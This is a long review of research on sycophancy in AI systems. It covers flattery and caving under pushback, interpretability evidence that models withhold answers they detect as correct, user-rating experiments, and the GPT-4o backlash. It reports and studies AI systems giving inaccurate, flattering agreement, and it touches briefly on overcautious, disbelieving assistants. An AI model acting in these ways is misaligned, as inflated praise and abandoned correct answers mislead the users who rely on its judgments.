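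Assistants gave undeserved agreement in 34.2% of cases on average to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it, so the people most likely to need a firm correction were less likely to get one. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message increased undeserved agreement in all 14 models. The average increase was about 7 percentage points, with 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Many of these messages were about morals, the user's self-image or the user's own work, whereas *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment* found much smaller changes on factual questions.

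A model that scores low on one sycophancy test may still be sycophantic in other ways. Some Claude models almost never agreed wrongly in the Meta researchers' test, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes overpraised users in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

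## Is the complaint really about honesty?

Training may explain why an assistant praises a weak business plan, but not why the plan's owner should mind. According to the honesty account, she minds because she can't tell what the assistant would have said if she had been hoping for a different answer. Even if the plan is good and the assistant says so, she has little reason to rely on its verdict, because it would probably have praised a bad plan too.

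This worry is much older than chatbots. Around AD 100, Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, in which he suggested pretending to change one's mind and watching whether the other person's opinions change too. The Reddit user who deliberately gave ChatGPT weak business logic did something similar. Robert Nozick made a more abstract version of the point in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), arguing that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. By that standard, the owner of the good plan correctly believes that it's good but doesn't know it. Many philosophers reject Nozick's condition as a definition of knowledge, but it describes fairly well what a flatterer's compliment lacks, even when the compliment is deserved.

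### How much does praise tell the user?

Suppose half of all drafts are good, and an assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it praises 475 good ones and 400 bad ones, so a praised draft has a 54% chance of being good, only slightly above the 50% the user could have assumed without asking. If the assistant instead praised 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, that chance would be 82%.

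The general rule is

odds after praise = odds before × (share of good drafts praised / share of bad drafts praised)

The ratio on the right is about 1.2 for the indiscriminate assistant and 4.5 for the discriminating one. The total amount of praise doesn't matter. An assistant that praised 19% of good drafts and 16% of bad ones would also have a ratio of about 1.2, so its rare compliments would be as uninformative as the indiscriminate assistant's frequent ones. Making an assistant colder therefore doesn't necessarily make it more informative.

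The indiscriminate assistant's criticism is more informative than its praise. It withholds praise from 25 good drafts and 100 bad ones, so a draft it doesn't praise has only a 20% chance of being good. But it withholds praise from just one draft in eight.

A user who knew these rates could allow for them, but she usually doesn't know them, because to learn them she would have to submit many drafts whose quality she already knew. If she mistakes the indiscriminate assistant for the discriminating one, she will expect about 18 of every 100 praised drafts to be bad, when 46 are. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied excessive praise and found that most of it exaggerated the quality of the user's work, which is the kind of praise she is most likely to act on.

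### Ignorance, persuasion and withholding

At least three things could lead an assistant to agree with the developer that floating point stores 0.10 exactly. The model may not know how floating point works (ignorance). It may have the right answer but treat her ten years of experience as a reason to doubt it (persuasion). Or it may have the right answer and no good reason to doubt it, but agree with her anyway (withholding). The reply is equally wrong in each case, but only withholding fits the ordinary idea of insincerity.

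To check whether a model repeats a user's mistake out of ignorance, researchers usually ask the same question without the user's opinion. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues ran their main tests only on questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Without this step, a measure of sycophancy also counts mistakes the model would have made anyway. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's belief in a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. But those figures cover all the questions, including any the models would have got wrong without the user's opinion, and a model guessing at random among four options would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

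A correct answer to the neutral question doesn't prove the model knows it, either. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will get 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. Asking each question several times in different wording would remove most of them.

An ordinary user can run the same test by opening a new conversation and asking the question without hinting at an answer. She can also make opposite claims in two separate conversations. If the assistant agrees both times, it can't have based both answers on the facts.

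### When is it reasonable to change an answer?

An assistant can reasonably change its answer because the user disagrees. If a nurse says a rash looks like shingles, shingles becomes more likely. A test that counts every change as sycophancy would penalise an assistant for taking that evidence into account.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to distinguish reasonable persuasion from deference to the user. They asked models for probabilities on questions without a certain answer, such as how a negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. Each question came in three versions: one with no opinion expressed, one in which a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user believed it. A model that treats opinions purely as evidence should change its probability by about the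 same amount whether the opinion comes from a stranger called Emma or from an equally uninformed user.

The researchers measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. This scale keeps changes comparable when a probability starts near 0 or 1. The last column of the table gives the effect of the user's opinion in a more familiar form.

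| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion | Effect of the further shift on a 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |

The smallest Llama model's answers barely changed when a third party gave an opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's opinion, which is hard to explain as persuasion. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted mostly because an opinion was given, and it made little difference whose it was. The additional shift when the opinion was the user's rather than a third party's was statistically significant in every model, but tiny in the two commercial ones.

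The figures depend on how many answers the researchers took to each question. With five answers instead of one, the further shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B but rose from 0.07 to 0.12 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison could also understate sycophancy, because a user who mentions only Emma's opinion may be hinting that she agrees with Emma. In real conversations, it could overstate sycophancy. A user asking about her own company usually knows more about it than a stranger does, so her opinion should move the assistant more.

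*BASIL* also compares each answer with the model's own stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It then learns that the buyer has raised her offer, which it considers 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the chance of a deal should now be

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

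If the model says 80% after the user predicts a deal, it has gone further than its own numbers support.

Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally increased this kind of error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had underreacted. This is largely arithmetic. If the correct estimate is 67%, moving towards a user who is hoping for a deal makes an estimate of 75% worse, but a small move can improve an estimate of 60%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of candour, because an assistant can reach a better answer by deferring to someone who happens to be right.

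Wang and colleagues have further evidence against the idea that models are reasonably persuaded by users' opinions, at least for small models. If the models had been weighing the user's opinion as evidence, an expert's should have counted for more than a beginner's. But they agreed about as often whether the user claimed to be a novice, a competent practitioner or an authority in the subject, and the rate varied by at most 4.4% for any model. The wording mattered more. The models agreed more often, by 13.6% on average, when the expert wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same credentials and belief to someone else. A larger model may well be better at taking credentials into account, which would make it more reasonable but also easier to fool with invented ones.

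### Does the model have the right answer when it agrees?

A model that answers a neutral question correctly may not have had that answer available while it was agreeing with the user. To study this, researchers look at the model's internal activity. They can estimate which answer the model favours at each layer. They can also copy activity from one run into another, or switch off an attention head (a component within a layer that carries information from one part of the text to another), and see what changes.

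The best evidence for withholding is Pandey (2026), *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a preprint covering twelve open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads twice, first by how differently they behaved when a user stated a wrong opinion and a correct one, then by how differently they behaved on false and true statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, switching off the shared heads raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. These heads apparently help the model resist a mistaken user but aren't needed to judge facts.

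But the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. It shows that a signal about the error normally stops Gemma from agreeing in many cases where it otherwise would. It doesn't show that the signal was present in the 28% of cases where the intact model agreed, and for the title to be right, the model would have to be withholding something in those cases. The check on Qwen3-8B is also weak. Switching off the heads left its accuracy at 50%, which is what guessing would score on a true-or-false test, so there was no accuracy to lose. In the 70-billion-parameter models, switching off the heads didn't show that the models needed them. Pandey suspects that other parts of these models can do the same work, and relies on different interventions there.

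Pandey also compared two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that started from the same weights but were trained differently afterward. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, yet most of the shared heads remained. This suggests that the later training changed how the model used information about errors but had little effect on the information itself. If so, teaching a model more facts wouldn't stop it from agreeing with mistakes it can already detect.

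Other studies make withholding look less likely. Wang and colleagues tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. A preference for the correct option emerged around layers 16 to 19 when the user had given no opinion, but no strong preference for it ever formed when the user had stated a wrong one. Copying activity from the no-opinion runs into the wrong-opinion runs reduced agreement with the user, and copying it the other way induced agreement. But the researchers did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the activity is very close to the finished answer, so the result reveals little about how the agreement arose.

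Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied an earlier stage of the process. They used only questions that a model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after the user suggested a wrong option. As a control, they swapped the letters on two options without stating an opinion, which created a legitimate reason for the model to choose a different letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swapped letters began to affect the answer only at layer 17, when the model was retrieving it. The user's opinion began to push the model towards the wrong answer earlier, at about layer 12. Switching off a small number of attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In the two other models they tested, the opinion was spread across more heads.

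This is more like a witness who misremembers because of a leading question than one who remembers the truth and hides it. But when the user wrote something like "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, the researchers found that a separate set of heads suppressed the correct answer the model had already given. Giving in to "Are you sure?" therefore looks more like withholding the truth than agreeing with a stated opinion does, even if the two replies are identical.

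The findings may be compatible. A model could carry a signal that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false without retrieving "Canberra", just as a person can sense that a claim is wrong before thinking of the correction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* offers some support for this. In the middle layers, a score based on internal activity could distinguish wrong agreement from justified agreement with more than 97% reliability. However, the claims in one group were false and the claims in the other were true, so the score may simply be detecting falsehood. Without intervention, the model also almost never agreed with the wrong sums used in this test, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a model does agree with a false claim. The paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement is related to deception.

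These findings may not apply to every assistant. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions look more like one thing inside Gemma-3-12B and more like two inside Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey also found that agreement on contested opinions used many of the same heads as agreement on facts but produced an unrelated signal. An assistant that praises a poem may therefore not be suppressing a different judgment. All these studies also used open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of ChatGPT or Claude. Their developers could run such tests and publish the results.

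### Can a system without intentions be insincere?

Even clear evidence of withholding wouldn't settle whether the assistant is dishonest. Du and colleagues point out that human sycophants flatter deliberately to get a promotion or a favour, whereas AI systems have no conscious goals or social position to advance. On this view, an assistant can't be insincere because it never means anything. Pandey uses "lying" only for a measurable signal and makes no claim about intent.

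The objection may be right that "insincere" is the wrong word, but it does little to answer the complaint. A fuel gauge that always reads full isn't lying, but a driver who relies on it will still run out of petrol. The calculation about drafts didn't depend on intentions either. Praise that good and bad work receive almost equally often is a poor guide to quality, whether the cause is self-interest, kindness or a reward model. The objection also applies to correct answers, because an assistant that believes nothing can't be sincere even when it is right. People still have good reason to want to know when they can rely on it.

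Some philosophers accuse chatbots of bullshitting rather than lying. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applied this distinction to chatbots, arguing that they produce plausible text without any concern for truth. The description fits indiscriminate praise well, since such praise barely changes with the quality of a user's draft. It fits Gemma less well, because a signal about whether the user is wrong affects how often the model agrees.

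The people who build assistants do have intentions, though. If a company advertises honest feedback while knowing that its assistant praises bad plans, it is deceiving its customers, regardless of what happens inside the model. Users who say "the AI is lying to me" may be blaming the model for the company's deception.

Another objection is that tact isn't deceit. A good editor doesn't list every weakness in a first novel, and Du and colleagues note that flattery needn't contain a falsehood, because it can work by playing up partial truths. But flattery can keep a person from learning something she could have been told tactfully. An assistant could tactfully tell the owner of the business plan that her pricing is careful but that delivery costs, which she has left out, would turn the profit into a loss. If it only called the plan promising, every word might be defensible and she would still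 lose money. Whether the assistant endorses the plan by not mentioning the costs depends on what she asked for. It does if she asked whether the plan was ready for investors, but not if she asked only for spelling corrections.

"Great question" may be only a courtesy. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant asked whether it is a lie to sign a letter "your obedient servant", and observed that this deceives nobody. An assistant that opens every reply with "Great question" probably deceives nobody either, at least among experienced users. The phrase has become a greeting, and its main drawback is that the assistant can no longer use it to point out an unusually good question. But this defence works only if the user recognises the convention. A newcomer may not, and someone desperate for encouragement may not want to. The defence also doesn't cover "your plan is ready for investors", which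 is a specific claim about the user's work.

Flattery from an assistant may also be harder to correct than flattery from a person. Du and colleagues observe that people often flatter each other in front of others, in meetings and at dinners, where an onlooker may roll her eyes. A conversation with an assistant usually has no onlookers. A human flatterer's personality and position also limit what he will say, and a boss can learn to discount praise from an employee who wants a promotion. An assistant has no such obvious motive, so its praise may look more impartial than a colleague's.

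### Do users mind the dishonesty or the manner?

In the ratings collected by Rehani and colleagues, obsequiousness put people off more clearly than uncritical agreement did. If people cared only about honesty, uncritical agreement should bother them more, because a false "you're right" can cost them money and "what a beautiful question" usually can't. The raters also tended to see more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic and agreeable.

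However, they had nothing at stake and may not have realised that the chatbot was wrong. Users can see gushing in a single reply, but they discover false agreement only when they check the facts or the error causes them a problem. The honesty account may therefore explain the complaints of people who have been misled better than it explains the irritation of people who have read "Great question" too many times. A useful test would be to show people the same flattering reply before and after telling them that the assistant had praised the opposite view to somebody else. If honesty is what matters to them, their opinion of the reply should fall sharply.

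## Why do many people prefer the flattery that others complain about?

In each of three sets of experiments from 2026, participants tended to give better ratings to assistants that took their side than to more critical ones, though users may still have good reason to object to flattery. The participants may not resemble the people who complain. Also, much of what participants liked was agreement, while many complaints are about compliments.

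### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one assistant by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version could never say the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

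Naveed and Fain first tested all four without human participants. They asked exam questions with no user opinion attached. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and had a simulated user keep challenging the answers. Other tests measured how often the assistant accepted a user's assumptions without question, and how often it sided with both parties when each described the same quarrel.

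| Version | Exam questions correct | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepts the user's assumptions | Sides with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The four versions did almost equally well on the exam questions, so the instructions changed how they responded to pressure, not how much they knew. The baseline is perhaps the most interesting, because it ended up wrong on four in ten TruthfulQA questions without being told to please anyone.

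Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant out of five. The objective version scored 3.66 for respecting their views, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

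Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these ratings. The baseline may already have been about as agreeable as people wanted. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed any difference, slightly more often than the hard-sycophantic version's did.

These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions have no agreed answer, so they barely tested the objective version's main strength, keeping a correct answer under pressure. Its prompt also told it to skip unnecessary praise and to point out flawed assumptions "even when not asked". Someone who says she would like Fridays off and gets a list of gaps in her reasoning may feel disrespected even if the list is accurate. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants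 disliked the disagreement or how it was expressed. The objective version's average rating of 3.66 is still above the middle of the scale, so on average people liked it, but less than the others.

Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. But they became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This drop in confidence could be a benefit, since someone who has heard a good counterargument perhaps ought to be less sure. The evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

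A further 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the assistant, which was told not to write the email for them. People who had the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven to nine for the others. Another language model graded the final emails from 0 to 5 and rated theirs no better. The results make a difference of more than about 0.2 points from the baseline unlikely. A short complaint to a shop leaves little room for candid criticism to help, so people may lose nothing by choosing the pleasanter assistant for tasks like this.

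### Is it the agreement or the tone?

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) separates disagreement from manner more clearly. The paper begins with tests of eleven models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

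The researchers then asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from that forum and to read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. People who got the endorsement rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, people who were endorsed also trusted the assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

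Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies for 804 of the people who imagined a dispute, making half warm and human and half neutral and machine-like. Tone didn't change how far the reply swayed people, and it had almost no effect on how they rated it, except for slightly affecting their trust in the assistant's integrity. At least in personal disputes, people seem to like hearing that they were right, and a friendly manner adds little.

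In the live chats, participants whose assistant endorsed them became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends than those whose assistant criticised them. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, omitting a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have preferred the agreeable reply partly because they did not want to hear that they had behaved badly. The preference could be weaker if the alternative were a reply that simply set out both sides.

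### What people say they want and what they choose

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Economists distinguish such stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices. If both are accurate, the same person may value truth in general but enjoy agreement in the moment, just as many people who want honest friends still call a sympathetic one after a break-up.

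*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want with a personal problem, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted far more emotional support and reassurance from a friend or relative than from an AI, but about as much practical information from either. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. People rated the sycophantic one as giving more emotional support and reassurance, which the first group had wanted mostly from friends and relatives, but no more information.

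In a later experiment, 500 people each had a short conversation with three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. One agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's view. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone. Afterwards, 54.6% of participants said they would most like to continue with the assistant that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a clear difference.

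Participants who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. Many of the people who preferred the sycophantic assistant therefore seem to have wanted to feel understood, rather than to have mistaken agreement for better advice.

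These studies don't show that the same person holds both preferences, because none of them asked people what they valued and then watched those people choose. People who want less sympathy from an AI than from a friend may still want some. The neutral assistant may also have seemed unnaturally flat, because the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from its replies.

A choice made after three exchanges also doesn't deserve more weight than what people say in surveys. It shows which conversation someone would like to continue, but like a thumbs-up, it comes before they have acted on any advice. Some users give their assistant standing instructions to be ruthless about their mistakes, which suggests they know that what they want in the moment may differ from what they want on reflection.

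Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people tire of constant agreement over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and those with an assistant had up to twelve conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though this measure was exploratory and they spent no less time with others. Three weeks is short compared with the years some people have used ChatGPT, and someone who discusses her problems every other day may tire of validation more slowly than a programmer who gets a compliment with every bug fix.

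### Flattery that people don't recognise

People may also dislike flattery only when they notice it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models merely echoed their views. Someone who thinks a favourable judgement is fair won't complain about flattery.

Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this more directly with 224 people. The assistant either complimented them or kept a neutral tone, and either moved towards their opinion or kept its own. People found it less authentic and trusted it less when it complimented them and moved towards their opinion, but found it more authentic and trusted it more when it moved towards their opinion in a neutral tone.

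A plausible reason is that a compliment reveals the assistant's aim to please. If an assistant says "What an insightful point!" and then drops its objection, the user may suspect that it would have dropped any objection. Without the compliment, it seems to have changed its mind because the user argued well. Sun warns that a neutral, adaptable assistant could lead people to trust it more than it deserves. If a provider responded to complaints by removing the compliments while the assistant still gave in, the complaints would probably stop, but users would lose one of their few warning signs.

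People can more easily tell when an assistant is wrong on questions of fact. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model. Those whose model agreed with false beliefs showed trust in it only 58% of the time and reported trusting it less by the end, while the other group came to trust theirs more. A quarrel with a flatmate has no correct answer to check against, so people can mistake the same kind of agreement for good judgement.

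People may object mainly to flattery they recognise, which could explain much of the apparent contradiction between the complaints and the experiments. "Great question!" is obvious flattery, and observers in the study by Rehani and colleagues disliked obsequiousness more clearly than uncritical agreement. Agreement is harder to recognise as flattery, and the flattery people preferred in the 2026 experiments was mostly agreement.

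But it can't be the whole explanation. In the three-week study, participants rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and they could tell the sycophantic assistant from the others. They liked the validation anyway, perhaps because they thought they deserved it. Scepticism about the source doesn't protect people much either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, yet its agreement made them just as sure that they were right.

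In the blog post *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke suggests that even users who hate praise are open to a subtler kind of flattery. He argues that newer models please clever people by raising objections that are easy for them to answer, which lets them feel that they welcome criticism. His evidence is that a model sometimes suggested reordering the argument in a draft, and when he gave the reordered version to a fresh copy of the same model, it suggested going back to the original order.

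That shows the criticism was worth little, but not that it was flattery. A model asked for suggestions will usually find some, whether or not the draft needs them, as will an editor paid to find problems. Goedecke's idea would be more convincing if models raised weaker objections with people who seemed proud of their work than with people who asked for harsh criticism, but he doesn't report testing this. Still, his idea is a useful warning to experts who judge an assistant's candour by how often it disagrees with them.

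### Who complains?

Different people may want different things. Even in the experiment where most people chose the sycophantic assistant, 227 of the 500 chose one of the other two. If a similar share of ChatGPT's users dislike constant agreement, there are enough of them to fill a forum with complaints.

Each participant made only one choice, though, so the result would look the same if 55% of people always preferred agreement, or if everyone preferred it 55% of the time, depending on their mood. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of sycophancy depended much on the personality traits they measured. They didn't test whether experts in a subject respond differently, which would matter most for experts' complaints.

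The people who complain are also not a random sample of users. Suppose a million people use an assistant, and 600,000 prefer it to be agreeable while 400,000 prefer it to be candid. Suppose also that 1% of the people who don't get what they want post a complaint, while 0.05% of the people who get what they want post something appreciative.

| Default | Complaints | Appreciative posts |
|---|---|---|
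| Agreeable | 4,000 | 300 |
| Candid | 6,000 | 200 |

More than 90% of the posts are complaints under either default. If the company switched from the flattering default to the less flattering one, forum readers would see complaints about flattery replaced by complaints about coldness, even though nobody had changed their mind.

The experiments have the opposite gap, because they recruited paid volunteers in the United States who were willing to talk to a chatbot about their opinions or problems, and people who dislike chatbots may not sign up. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. The LGBTQ+ participants reported using them less, and gave concern about sycophancy as one reason. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people.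 But the survey suggests that some people respond to flattery by avoiding chatbots. These people don't post on ChatGPT forums or press thumbs-down, and they would not have appeared in the A/B test that made the withdrawn GPT-4o update look popular.

### The backlash against GPT-5

In August 2025, many users asked OpenAI to bring back an older ChatGPT model after its replacement seemed colder. The company had released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, just over three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update. Some users described losing a friend, and they later campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that some users had asked for the old ChatGPT because nobody in their lives had ever been supportive of them.

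OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. About a week after GPT-5's launch, it announced that it was making the new model warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Other users complain about this kind of phrase, but OpenAI was treating warmth and sycophancy as separate.

Some of these users probably did want flattery, and Goedecke calls GPT-4o OpenAI's most sycophantic model. But users also had other reasons to be angry. OpenAI had removed a product they relied on without much warning, and their prompts and writing routines no longer worked as before. A novelist who used GPT-4o as a co-writer, for example, could reasonably complain that the style had changed overnight. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower models also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman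 put it.

The size of the protest is also a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that would be hundreds of thousands of people. By then, only subscribers who looked for the model could use it, so the figure leaves out everyone who had liked it but given up.

The later complaints about preachy models aren't necessarily requests for flattery either. When a user asks for information and the assistant tells her to take a breath, it has misjudged her emotional state without agreeing with her or giving her an honest assessment. Both a more candid assistant and a more flattering one would have left that advice out.

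### Is sycophancy mostly a matter of phrasing?

Some users think the campaign against sycophancy has made assistants worse. In *AI sycophancy panic*, an essay from the GitHub project Vibesbench, firasd argues that much of the talk about sycophancy concerns phrasing, and that attempts to correct it have made assistants dull and disbelieving.

The preference for flattery is partly reasonable. "You're absolutely right" takes a second to read and may be followed by an excellent answer, while disbelief can waste much more of the user's time. If a user mentions that her bank closed last week, an assistant whose training data ended months ago might insist that it is still open. She then has to prove something she already knows before she can get help. Researchers have also used the word "sycophancy" very loosely, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026),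 so a provider could remove only the compliments and announce that it had reduced sycophancy.

But caving under pressure is separate from phrasing, and researchers can measure it without considering tone. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the hard-sycophantic and objective assistants had about the same knowledge, yet after repeated challenges the sycophantic one had 8.7% of its answers right, compared with 81.9% for the objective one. Changing the wording wouldn't make up for that gap. The unmodified model also scored 22 points below the objective one, so the problem isn't limited to assistants instructed to be sycophantic.

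Sycophancy is harder to measure when a question has no correct answer. Anthropic's study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted in Willison (2026), used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. The study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These criteria cover much more than phrasing, but scoring a conversation about religion means judging how much pushback a person's beliefs deserve, and people will disagree about that far more than about a TruthfulQA question.

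The essay's worry about disbelief also points to a weakness in many tests of caving, because the user in those tests is always wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then meets an objection to every answer. The user is right about the 30 mistakes and wrong about the rest. A stubborn assistant that never changes its answers ends with 70 correct. A discerning one accepts 27 of the 30 corrections and wrongly gives in on seven of the 70 other objections, so it ends with 90. But a test that used only the 70 invalid objections would give the stubborn assistant 100% and the discerning one 90%. A developer who trained against that test alone could well end up with the disbelieving assistant that firasd describes.

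None of the four versions that Naveed and Fain tested was both friendly and firm on facts. The soft-sycophantic one came closest, but they had prompted it to treat any pushback as a strong reason to revise its answer. People who found the objective assistant disrespectful might therefore have accepted the same corrections from a kinder one. Such an assistant may be hard to train, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

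## Is the complaint really about status?

A user may hate "Great question!" even though it tells her nothing false and takes a second to read. According to the status account, she dislikes what the phrase implies about her. This account combines four claims, and a person could accept one and reject the rest. First, a simple answer or easy praise may imply that the user has low ability. Second, praise may do nothing for her standing if the assistant praises everyone. Third, scorning flattery in public may show other people that she is hard to fool. Fourth, if she is an expert, she may be defending a profession that assistants threaten.

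### Face and politeness

In his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the favourable self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. Listeners usually help them keep it, for example by pretending not to notice a mistake. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea, distinguishing positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to be free from other people's demands. A compliment supports positive face. "You might want to check the index" respects negative face better than "Check the index" because it leaves the decision to the listener.

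In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson estimate how much a remark threatens the listener's face with a simple sum:

weight = distance + power + imposition

Distance is how socially remote the two people are, power is the listener's power over the speaker, and imposition is how serious their culture considers that kind of remark. The greater these three are in combination, the more the speaker softens the remark. A database administrator might tell a colleague "that's the wrong column type" but ask her director whether he has considered another type.

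A listener can also infer why a speaker softened a remark. If an assistant corrects a trivial slip with a compliment, an apology and several hedges, the user may feel that it is treating her as important, or that it expects even a trivial correction to hurt her. The same politeness can therefore seem deferential or condescending, and the formula can't predict which.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used face theory to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no correct answer. They define sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much, and their benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers five such behaviours. To measure four of these, they gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice, had GPT-4o label the replies, and compared them with human replies.

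| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or thinking differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

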